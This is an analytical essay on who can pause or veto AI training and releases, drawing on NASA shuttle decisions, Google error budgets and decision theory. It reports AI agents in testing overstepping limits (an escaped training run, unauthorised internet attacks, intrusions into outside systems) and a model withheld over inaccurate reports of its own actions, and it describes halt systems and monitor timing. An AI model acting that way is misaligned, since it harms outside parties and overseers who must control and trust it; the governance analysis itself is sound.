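Judging by the public record, OpenAI's August pause was more likely a choice by executives than a refusal by safeguards staff. Inquirer reported that Altman explained the pause by saying OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Pachocki, who briefed reporters before the announcement, called it a first step towards coordinating the pace of development between companies and countries. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI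 had also shifted resources towards safety, which normally requires a decision by senior management.

Judging by his title, Carroll's role is closer to the safeguards team (RSI usually stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems). He wrote on X in September that use of the most capable models "remains stopped until we have hardened our systems further", according to Kahn. He may have asked for the halt or only announced it. The person who stopped the escaped run by hand seems a better example of an employee using a power to stop something, but OpenAI has not identified that person.

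Even if executives gave the orders, they may have had little choice. OpenAI faced pressure from lawmakers, and more than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. Staff could also have told Altman privately that they could no longer vouch for the research environments. When an executive halts training on that advice, the staff have much of the real authority even though the executive has formal authority over the decision. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini, but its announcement the same day named the incident as one of two reasons for the added urgency.

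OpenAI also withheld a new model that autumn over safety concerns, including whether the model stayed within what a user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, dated 29 September, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

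This case is closer to a dispute about shipping than the training halts were, and it suggests that poor test results can delay an OpenAI launch. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing the model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how companies make such choices, and independent oversight so that the choices do not depend on a voluntary process. His request seems modest, because a company has less reason to hide how it decided to withhold a model than how it decided to ship one against advice.

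### Reviews before staff use and before release

On 18 November, OpenAI described how it would manage a model from training to release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, so a model that behaves well should not pass automatically if its monitor is unfinished.

| Review | Evidence OpenAI described | Who approves |
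|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model, including replays of earlier coding sessions | No published name or post |
| From staff use to release | More safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, warnings raised during staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing | The chief executive or a designated person, under the Preparedness Framework |

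The first review matters because the model can then have access, in staff use, to the internet and to OpenAI's source code, internal infrastructure and employee Slack messages. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. At this stage, OpenAI runs classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same configuration as for the public. A safeguards team therefore needs working classifiers before colleagues get the model, so some of the argument about an unfinished classifier should happen weeks earlier.

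The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any of the stages, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞. "May" leaves open whether the group reviews every move into staff use or only some, and the committee's oversight does not mean it has to approve each one. If the head of research can approve the first review alone, the training team is in effect checking its own model. Requiring the head of safeguards to sign too would give that person the power to block staff use, which no one below the chief executive clearly has under OpenAI's older rules.

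The advisory group can only recommend against a launch, but it has the final say on one matter, which is whether to publish an incident of model misbehaviour when staff disagree. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish one. Publication can make a hasty launch of the same model much harder to defend.

OpenAI has also begun to ask for safety cases during training. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. If the evidence doesn't meet its standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release. This could allow a hold at every stage, but it would be a weaker check if the people running the training, who are well placed to write the safety case, also judged it.

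### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

The most concrete addition is Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists its announcement on 9 November. The model's output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order. Control Room cuts off the service that runs the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote a job forgot to include a way to stop it. The delay occurs because the service stores its permission to run the model for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

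Output also stops if Control Room fails. This is a cautious choice, since a fault in the safety system interrupts research instead of leaving models running with no way to cut them off. Separately, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system pages the security staff and stops the job automatically. In September the automatic stop was the part that failed, so a second, independent way to cut off the model is a sensible fix.

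But the 35 seconds OpenAI has promised start when someone orders the halt, not when the alarm sounds. In September, 35 seconds would have been less than half a percent of the time between a person acknowledging the alert and the end of the run. Suppose a monitor flags a large training run at two in the morning. The safeguards engineer on call thinks the model is probing the network, but the research lead thinks the alarm is false and points out that restarting the run will waste a day of computing. If the engineer can order the halt alone, the model stops in 35 seconds and they can settle the disagreement afterwards, whereas if the research lead has to consent, the model keeps running until they agree.

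OpenAI does not seem to have published who may give that order or, nearly as important, who may lift a halt. The August rule expected the safety, security and research teams to pause a run they could not clear, which suggests that people in all three should be able to give the order. The engineer's halt may be only a brief interruption unless a restart requires the safety team's agreement, based on evidence of a false alarm, because the research lead could otherwise restart the job a minute later.

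Giving many people the power to stop a run would lead to some unnecessary halts, and someone could misuse it in an unrelated dispute. But a wrongly stopped run usually just wastes computing time and delays the work, while a model on someone else's network can do damage that OpenAI cannot undo. This justifies letting a single engineer stop a run but requiring at least two teams to agree to restart it.

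### Why a decision at release comes too late

A veto over launches works for dangers that appear when the public gets a model, such as a stranger asking it for help with an attack, but not for harm the model causes while its developers are still training or testing it. Kahn reported that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents since July in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during testing, according to Inquirer. The people who ran those systems had not chosen to use a new model and could not have protected themselves by waiting for a safer version.

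The testing that informs a launch decision can itself be risky, because OpenAI has to remove some of a model's protections to find out how dangerous it is. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models in the July incident were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing of cyber risks. Based on later tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards then applied to paying customers' requests would have prevented the incident. The company's protections were therefore weaker in its internal cyber tests than in its products.

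OpenAI gives other reasons for strict controls during research. The models have not yet had all the safety training they need for release. Researchers sometimes use them on a scale that customers rarely would, as when the company set 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem about fluid flow. Models also take huge numbers of actions during training, and no one reads them individually. A reviewer who first sees the model a month before launch can only review a record of this activity after it has happened.

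Pausing a model during training has drawbacks that delaying its launch does not. The September halt stopped evaluations as well as training, including some of the tests that a safeguards team needs. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and proposed common rules requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits. Such rules would help because a head of training could no longer argue that a competitor was free to continue. Condon reported that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, so its staff will probably face this choice repeatedly.

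Some employees may already want another pause. On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release. These fears do not prove that the models are dangerous, though employees may have seen results that the public has not. Anthropic's delay to pretraining became public six days later, but the timing is not evidence that worried staff caused it. An OpenAI employee with the same fear could now raise it at the review held before staff use a model, months before the company has promised customers anything. OpenAI has not published a rule allowing that employee or the safeguards team to refuse approval at that point.

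## How NASA and Google's reliability engineers divide the launch decision

NASA lost two space shuttles after managers discounted engineers' worries or never heard them. It then gave its engineering and safety chiefs a line of authority separate from the people running the missions. At Google, reliability engineers and product developers agree in advance how much a service may fail, and the developers stop releasing changes once it reaches that limit. NASA and Google designed these arrangements for rockets and online services, so they are only a partial analogy for AI safeguards.

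### Challenger: a refusal that lasted about half an hour

In January 1986, NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a morning when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between booster segments. Cold rubber is harder, so a seal might close the joint too slowly and let hot gas through.

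According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call the evening before the launch that the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that soot had got past the seals on that flight. Their vice president, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below that temperature. Joe Kilminster, the manager who signed Thiokol's launch approvals, said he could not recommend a launch either.

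This recommendation briefly blocked the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said it appalled him but that he would not launch against Thiokol's objection. The launch could then go ahead only if Thiokol reversed its position.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers went through the evidence again, Arnold Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Roger Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. The senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then said the managers had to decide, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch, and Kilminster read their reasons to NASA. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching. The next morning Challenger broke apart about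 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers admitted that their evidence was incomplete. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which weakened the case that cold was to blame. Normally Thiokol had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready, but Lund testified that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have proved that. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on the day of the accident. The people who tested the GPT-4o update were in a similar position.

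NASA fixes launch commit criteria before a countdown, and a violation of one normally stops the launch. No criterion covered the temperature of the joints, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was trying to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. His complaint about the timing was fair, but it was a poor reason to launch. The flight with the 53°F seals had taken place a year earlier. If NASA and Thiokol had turned its result into a criterion then, the engineers would not have needed to win an argument at eleven at night. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would have expected the criteria to include such a limit and would not have launched in violation of it.

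Thomas had not heard of Thiokol's objection, and neither had Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, or Jesse Moore, the NASA official at the top of the launch chain. Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, considered the matter settled at their own level. They telephoned Aldrich late that night about bad weather in the area where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, though officials' claims after a disaster that they would have stopped it are not the best evidence.

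Mulloy had also controlled an earlier hold. After a seal eroded on a 1985 flight, he imposed a launch constraint on the boosters, then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. A hold is very weak when the same manager can impose it, lift it and keep both actions from his superiors. The commission found that managers had first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

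### Columbia and the proposal for an independent authority

Seventeen years later, a 1.67-pound piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in its left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the wing, but managers had refused, again reversing the burden of proof. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the refusal left engineers having to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images they needed to do so.

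The board blamed both the foam and the way NASA divided authority. The Shuttle Program, which flew the missions, controlled the schedule, budget, safety, technical requirements and waivers to those requirements. It had granted more than 3,200 waivers for critical parts, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported. Safety staff also relied on the programme for most of their funding, and the board found they had been largely silent in discussions about the damaged wing.

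The board recommended a Technical Engineering Authority that would set technical standards, be the "sole waiver-granting authority" for them, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which can determine whether a problem gets reviewed. Before the Challenger accident, the booster managers had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so reports about it did not go up to Aldrich for review. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute at OpenAI concerned a similar power to decide what needs a review.

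NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would not be responsible for the programme's schedule or costs. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be a group that controlled the pass mark for a classifier, had sole power to waive it for a model, and had a budget that the head of training and the product executives could not cut. None of the AI companies' published frameworks creates a group with all of these powers.

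The board had examples of this working. In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, a programme manager can change a safety requirement only if both the organisation responsible for it and another that checks compliance approve. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies US Air Force rockets before launch, has no stake in their schedule or cost. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

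Those failure rates differ greatly, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the independent check, since the Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch. The examples do show that an organisation with an independent technical authority can still launch.

### How NASA changed the proposal

NASA first set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. A task group that reviewed the agency's return to flight judged that this met the intent of the recommendation, SpaceRef reported. The original plan gave individual engineers "warrants", or formal powers over technical requirements, and made them independent of the programmes' management and funding. NASA later moved away from this plan, according to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a presentation by staff at its Goddard center (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023).

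Under the later arrangement, engineering and safety each have a technical authority with its own funding and a chain of command separate from the programme's. A third technical authority covers health and medical matters. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explains that if a technical authority refuses a project manager's request to depart from a requirement, the manager can accept the ruling, withdraw the request or ask for a review one level up. The manager cannot override the refusal alone. But all the chains end with the NASA administrator, who also answers for the schedule and the budget, so the technical authorities are independent of the programme but not of the head of the agency.

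Anyone at NASA can also file a formal dissent against a decision. The two sides first agree on what they disagree about, then each sets out the risks as it sees them, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal up the chain, as far as the administrator. NASA forbids retaliation. Hyde and colleagues also describe a drawback they call churn, in which some people delay a decision by threatening to file a dissent and others keep complaining about a settled decision without ever filing one. A company that adopted this process would want a short filing deadline, so that objectors had to either make their case or let the launch proceed.

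### STS-121: two no-go votes and a launch

NASA's two most senior technical officials voted against launching the shuttle Discovery on flight STS-121, which was planned for 1 July 2006. The flight is a good test of the common claim that a single "no-go" stops a rocket launch.

They were worried about ice-frost ramps, 37 pieces of foam that covered metal fittings on the fuel tank. Engineers had discovered how this foam could crack and come loose, but the new design they tried did worse in a wind tunnel. NASA rated the risk "probable/catastrophic". According to Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, this meant loose foam would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights with the old design. No shuttle had flown before with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

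That rating already limited who could approve the flight. Wayne Hale, who ran the shuttle programme, said at NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006) that the risk was too high for him to accept by himself. He recommended flying, but the agency's leaders had to make the decision.

Kestenbaum (2006) reported that about 20 senior officials voted at the end of a two-day readiness review in June, and that two of them, chief engineer Chris Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor, said no-go. A propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centres had also called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). But the office responsible for the fuel tank voted to fly, provided NASA redesigned the ramps as soon as it could.

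NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. He told reporters that engineering and safety staff had a duty to say exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice". He said unanimity was "not the method that we are using", arguing that NASA would not need an administrator if it flew only when everyone agreed.

A no-go in a readiness review does not automatically stop a launch. It is more likely to do so during a countdown, when controllers compare the vehicle and the weather with criteria fixed beforehand. Even then, some criteria are only advisory, such as the one for weather in the booster recovery area that Challenger's managers set aside. A no-go based on a breach of a firm criterion normally stops a launch, but one based on an official's judgment goes to someone with the authority to accept the risk.

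### Was Griffin right to overrule them?

Griffin gave several reasons. No shuttle had been lost to the ramps in 114 flights, and he thought the computer models overstated the danger. Damage from loose foam would endanger the shuttle on its return to Earth, and the crew could stay aboard the International Space Station instead. NASA also had to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and he did not want to crowd the remaining flights into the last year or two. He accepted that he was risking the programme, and said he would move to shut it down if NASA lost another shuttle.

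The flight record is the weakest of these reasons. If "probable" meant an even chance of losing a shuttle to the ramps over 100 flights, or about 0.7% per flight, NASA would still have had a 45% chance of getting through 114 flights without such a loss. The clean record was therefore consistent with the engineers' rating. But on the same assumption, Griffin could have been right to fly even if Scolese and O'Connor were right about the ramps. The chance of losing Discovery on this one flight would have been under 1%, and the chance of losing a shuttle over four flights, while NASA worked on a better design, would have been about 3%.

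The rescue plan is the strongest reason. NASA expected to launch another shuttle, Atlantis, within about seven weeks of a call for help, and the crew could live on the station for about 82 days, so the risk was of losing a vehicle rather than lives. But a fallback is much less useful if it shares the original's fault, and O'Connor acknowledged that Atlantis would fly with the same foam ramps. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the GPT-4o version it restored was also too flattering.

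Discovery flew in July 2006 and returned safely. With a risk of around 1%, a safe return was likely whichever side was right, so we can learn very little about the decision from the outcome.

### What the two objectors wrote

The two officials still had to sign the certificate declaring Discovery ready to fly. Both crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission", according to *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006). Scolese wrote that he remained no-go because NASA might lose the vehicle, but would not appeal because the crew could shelter on the station. O'Connor wrote much the same and added that he concurred with going ahead.

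O'Connor admitted that this looked odd. He told reporters that he considered the risk unacceptable for the programme to take but acceptable if the administrator took it. Normally an objection at the review would have led to a separate appeal, but Griffin had attended the review, so O'Connor had already made his appeal and lost. His vote could not stop the launch, but it ensured that the head of the agency accepted the risk and had to defend the decision in public.

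At the end of the conference call before the Challenger launch in 1986, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with launching. Nobody spoke, although several people on the call had argued against it that evening. In 2006, NASA polled officials one by one and made each of them sign, so none of them could stay silent and an objection could not get lost between levels of management.

None of the AI launches described earlier left a public record like this. Scolese and O'Connor issued a statement (NASA, 2006) two days after the review and answered reporters' questions two days after that, more than a week before the planned launch. Readers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card cannot tell whether anyone dissented. An AI company could require its head of safeguards to sign each release and write in any reservations, even if the chief executive kept the final decision. This would take almost no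 effort, and it would mainly affect a chief executive who was inclined to launch against advice but did not want to explain why.

The signatures would be of little use if the objectors feared for their jobs. Griffin called both men long-standing friends and said he had the greatest respect for them, which may be one reason they felt able to vote as they did. A safeguards lead who has known the chief executive for six months may find it harder to object.

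### Google's error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers keep its online services running and respond to alarms when something breaks. They have a standing conflict with the developers, who want to release new features. The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering explains that most outages follow a change, so the developers' launches often cause problems that the reliability engineers have to fix. Training and safeguards teams have a similar conflict.

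Google's answer is to agree on an acceptable amount of failure before anyone argues about a particular release. The agreed target is a service level objective, or SLO, and the error budget is whatever is left over:

error budget = 100% − SLO

A service with a 99.9% availability target has an error budget of 0.1%. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, it may be down for 43.2 minutes, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Engineers can also count failed requests. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail on 1,000 of them.

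Suppose a faulty release takes a service down for half an hour. The developers have 13.2 minutes of allowed downtime left and can keep releasing, though they will probably be more careful. A second outage, of 15 minutes, puts them over the limit. Under Thurgood's policy, written for an imaginary mobile game, they must then halt all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent class of bug until the service is back within its target. A developer can't get a new feature released during the halt by arguing that it is important.

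In the terms used for AI launches, this is a hold with a condition that anyone can check. It is much more precise than OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The teams also negotiate the target months ahead, before anyone has announced a launch date, which helps the people who want to wait. Mulloy could not have accused Thiokol of inventing a limit on the eve of a launch if the limit had been set a year earlier.

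The budget also limits the reliability engineers, who cannot hold up a release just because they are nervous while some of the budget remains. Google chooses not to aim for 100% reliability. Its *Embracing Risk* argues that extreme reliability slows development and raises costs, and that users rarely notice it because their phone network fails more often than the service does.

### Who sets the number and who can set it aside

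O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* has the business or the product set the reliability target, rather than leaving it to the reliability engineers alone. This is sensible for a game, since the people who run the business know how much downtime players will tolerate. For a dangerous AI model, it would let the side that wants to launch decide how good the safeguards have to be. NASA's board proposed that the technical authority set the standards instead.

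Google also lets some people make exceptions. If the parties disagree about how to calculate the budget or what to do when it runs out, under Thurgood's policy the dispute goes to the chief technology officer. In a worked example from Google Cloud, one outage uses 70% of a 30-day budget and, together with background errors, puts the service over its limit. If the reliability engineers judge that this kind of fault is rare enough or that they have dealt with it, they can treat the service as back within its target, and releases continue. Google Cloud says the policy deliberately favours development speed.

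Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* makes a stronger claim, that error budgets "eliminate the structural tension" between the two groups. That seems too optimistic, since people still argue about which errors count and whose fault they were, and Thurgood's policy needs a way to settle those disputes. But an argument about whether an outage lasted 40 minutes or 45 is much easier to settle than one about whether a product is safe enough.

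Small details of the calculation can also change how long a hold lasts. If the budget resets on the first of each month, an outage on the 30th may stop releases for a day, while the same outage on the 2nd stops them for four weeks. Google Cloud (2018) therefore recommends a rolling period, in which each outage counts for the same length of time regardless of its date. It also warns that developers often keep writing code during a freeze, and that the accumulated changes almost inevitably include broken ones when releases resume. Similarly, a safeguards team that holds a model for two months might then receive a very different model, with more to test.

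### Launch reviews and handing back the pager

Google's reliability engineers also have influence because developers want their help. Before agreeing to run a service, the engineers review whether it is ready for heavy use. Launch specialists also check major releases for known causes of failure. Developers who skip this work may have to run the service themselves. The engineers can also hand back a service that keeps breaking if its developers will not fix it, and the developers then have to respond to failures at any hour.

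This gives the engineers leverage without a veto, because they can make the people who want a bad launch deal with its consequences. It also corrects an imbalance that exists at AI companies, where one team may gain most from a launch while another handles the abuse that follows.

Safeguards staff could not safely copy the reliability engineers' threat to stop running a service. Developers can usually keep a photo-sharing service running, perhaps badly, after reliability engineers hand it back, but if the safeguards team stopped running the classifiers for a dangerous model, the public would lose that protection and the training team might lack the skills to replace it. A chief executive would also know that responsible staff were unlikely to carry out the threat. The company could still adopt the milder part of the idea by putting members of the training team on the rota that handles misuse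 after a launch, which would give them a reason to check that the classifier is finished.

### Which AI failures could have a budget

An error budget works when failures are common enough to count, easy to see and possible to recover from. Only some failures of AI safeguards meet those conditions.

| What the company would count | Can it measure this in a month? | Can it recover from a failure? |
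|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that the classifier refuses | Yes, by reviewing a sample of refusals | Mostly, since the user can usually try again |
| Minutes when monitoring is down | Yes, from system logs | Partly, if it checks the stored conversations later |
| Harmful requests that the classifier misses | Only the ones someone finds | It can fix the gap but not recall the answers |
| Attacks that kill many people | No, they are too rare | No |

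Wrongful refusals are the best candidate. In the earlier hypothetical service with a million requests a day, the two teams could agree that the safeguards may refuse up to 1,000 harmless requests daily. As long as wrongful refusals stayed within that limit, the training team could not demand a looser classifier. If wrongful refusals exceeded it, the safeguards team would have to improve the classifier before making it stricter.

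Monitoring could also have a budget, though even a good target looks less reassuring here. If monitoring works 99.9% of the time, it is down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. The hypothetical service receives 100 seriously harmful requests a day, so about three would arrive while monitoring was down. A company can avoid leaving those requests unmonitored by stopping the model whenever the monitor fails, much as OpenAI's Control Room cuts off research jobs. Customers then lose some time, but the public is not exposed to an unmonitored model.

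Missed requests are much harder to count. When a web server fails, it usually leaves an error in a log, but a harmful request that gets past a classifier looks like any other approved request. The hypothetical classifier at its strict setting misses five harmful requests a day out of a million requests. Staff who read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 5% chance of finding a miss, and would have to read 200,000 to expect to find one. A month with no recorded failures could mean that the safeguards worked or that staff didn't notice the failures.

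A month without an incident is almost no evidence that safeguards prevent the gravest harms. If a model's safeguards would allow one catastrophic attack every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in 30 days is about 99%. If the safeguards were ten times worse, the chance would still be about 92%. A chief executive could hardly tell the two apart from a clean record, and by the time the record was informative, the harm would have happened. Griffin's 114 flights were weak evidence for the same reason.

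Using up the error budget also does a different kind of harm when a model's safeguards fail. Google can tolerate 43 minutes of downtime because users come back when the service does, but deaths in an attack are permanent. Unlike most players of a game, some of a model's users search for weaknesses and share them, so one working jailbreak could use up a month's allowance in an hour.

The penalty, a freeze on changes, fits AI less well. Thurgood estimates that changes cause about 70% of outages, so a freeze removes the main cause of further outages. But if a released model is already helping attackers, delaying the next model doesn't stop them. The company has to restrict or withdraw the released model, and the next one may even contain the fix.

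### A pass mark agreed before the launch

An AI company could keep the most useful part of Google's method, the number agreed beforehand, but apply it to tests instead of real harm. Three months before a launch, the two teams might agree to hold the model back unless its classifier blocks 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests, including all of the most dangerous kind. This is closer to one of NASA's launch commit criteria than to an error budget, because the company can find out that its safeguards are too weak without anyone being hurt. It would also be new for most of the industry, since Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks rarely set numerical targets for safeguards.

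Test scores have weaknesses. If engineers tune the classifier on the same requests used to judge it, it can pass without getting much better at stopping new attacks, so the safeguards team would need to keep some of the test secret and replace it regularly. A score also doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to test for. For those, the company still depends on someone like Boisjoly, who can see that something is wrong but can't yet prove it. NASA lets that person force the decision up to a named official who has to accept the risk, whereas Google's method lets a service with budget left release even if its engineers object. An AI company could use test scores for the faults it can measure and signed objections for the rest.

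## What a second veto buys and what it costs

A signed objection like the ones at NASA makes a launch harder to defend but doesn't stop it. Giving a safeguards team a launch veto would stop more unsound releases, but also more sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on whether the two teams tend to make the same mistakes.

### One approval or two

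*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to another, and either of them can approve it. If the reviewers are equally good in both systems, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones.

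Suppose a company's staff propose 1,000 launches, and 200 are unsound, meaning the company would not make them if it knew all the facts. The training team and the safeguards team each approve 90% of the sound launches and 30% of the unsound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of unsound launches get through. So do 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sound launches, which means the company wrongly stops the other 19%.

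| Rule | Unsound launches that go ahead, out of 200 | Sound launches stopped, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Either team may approve | 102 (51%) | 8 (1%) |
| One team decides | 60 (30%) | 80 (10%) |
| Both teams must approve | 18 (9%) | 152 (19%) |

Compared with a single decider, adding a second veto prevents 42 more unsound launches but also stops 72 more sound ones. It is worthwhile if an unsound launch does more than 72/42, or about 1.7, times as much harm as wrongly stopping a sound one. A model that helps people break into hospital networks surely meets that threshold, especially since a stopped launch is often only delayed by a few weeks. A slightly faster version of a harmless model may not, so a company could reasonably require two approvals only for its most dangerous models.

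Sah and Stiglitz explain the comparison through mixed reviews. If the teams agree, it makes no difference which rule the company uses. In the example, the training team approves and the safeguards team refuses 114 launches, of which 42, or 37%, are unsound. The safeguards team is therefore wrong in most of these disputes, yet the company should still side with it if unsound launches are costly enough. In general, the second veto pays when

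u × b(1 − b) × L > (1 − u) × g(1 − g) × C

Here u is the share of proposed launches that are unsound, b is the chance that a team approves an unsound launch, and g is the chance that it approves a sound one. L is the loss from an unsound launch, and C is the loss from wrongly stopping a sound one.

Each additional required signature prevents fewer unsound launches than the one before. A third independent team with the same error rates would prevent about 13 more unsound launches but stop about 65 more sound ones, so adding it is worthwhile only if an unsound launch is more than 5.1 times as harmful as stopping a sound one. Reviews also take staff and time, which Sah and Stiglitz (1988) accounted for in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* when they worked out how many reviewers an organisation should have.

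The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on which launches are unsound, but companies have no common standard for judging that. One unsolved question in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is how to make developers' criteria for accepting risk consistent enough for outsiders to compare.

### When the second team copies the first

If the safeguards team copies the training team's answer half the time, perhaps because it had no time to run its own tests, the second approval adds nothing on those launches. The company then lets through 19.5% of unsound launches, halfway between 30% and 9%, and stops 14.5% of sound ones, halfway between 10% and 19%.

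The second veto now prevents 21 unsound launches and stops 36 more sound ones. The break-even point is still about 1.7, but the company gets only half the benefit. If an unsound launch is ten times as bad as a wrongly stopped one, an independent veto saves the equivalent of 348 wrongly stopped launches, and the half-copied veto saves 174. The company could double the value of this veto without changing who holds it by giving the safeguards team its own computing time and the final model early enough to test.

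Both teams can also make the same mistake. If they rely on the same benchmark and it misses a dangerous ability, both will approve the model, and the second approval adds little protection.

Reviewers may also relax because they know someone else is checking. Under Sah and Stiglitz's assumptions this is rational, and reviewers in a hierarchy should each set a lower bar than reviewers in a polyarchy. In the example, the training team's review cuts the share of proposed launches that are unsound from 20% to under 8% before the safeguards team sees them. But if each team relaxes enough to approve more than about 55% of unsound launches, the two together let more of them through than a single careful decision-maker would.

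### Who should propose and who should ratify

Some of the independence has to come from the way a company assigns jobs. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the results. They argued that organisations whose managers make decisions with other people's money survive partly because the people who propose and carry out a decision are not the ones who ratify and monitor it. Auditors similarly advise that whoever sends out the bills should not also record the payments.

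By this argument, the training team should not approve the launch of its own model. The safeguards team also approves its own work when it certifies that its classifier is good enough. Its refusals are fairly credible, because refusing means admitting that its part isn't ready, but someone else should check its approvals.

The argument applies less well to harm outside the company. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote out directors, which pushes companies to protect them. Most people a cyberattack would hurt can do neither, so competition gives an AI company much less reason to set up the same separation to protect them.

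Rogers and Blenko (2006), in *Who Has the D?*, worried more about decisions that get stuck. The two Bain & Company consultants advised giving each decision to one named person, who has "the D". Other people recommend, give input, carry out the decision or have to agree to it. Those who must agree can veto a proposal, but they then have to work out an alternative with the person who made it or take the dispute to the person with the D. That person can override the veto, so it is not a launch veto.

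Rogers and Blenko would give a veto to only a few people, such as executives responsible for legal compliance or the heads of units that the decision will significantly affect. A head of safeguards has a good claim to be one of them. Their evidence is mostly success stories about companies such as British American Tobacco, told by people who sell the method. They also write that a good decision executed quickly often beats a brilliant one executed slowly. That is sensible advice for choosing a supplier the company can replace, but much less convincing for a release it can't fully undo.

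### What frequent overruling does to the evidence

A person with the D who overrules the safeguards team too often may end up with less information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who each choose how hard to investigate a set of possible projects. If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate learns them, she approves his recommendation, so he has real authority without formal authority.

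The subordinate's investigation changes the outcome only when the boss is uninformed. If E is the chance that she is informed and b is the value he places on his preferred project, his expected gain from learning the facts is (1 − E) × b. When E rises from 20% to 60%, that gain falls from 0.8b to 0.4b, so he investigates less.

Similarly, a safeguards team that expects the chief executive to ignore its findings has less reason to spend weeks on a difficult test. The chief executive keeps the right to decide but has less evidence. Some staff would do the work anyway out of conscience or professional pride, motives that the theoretical model leaves out.

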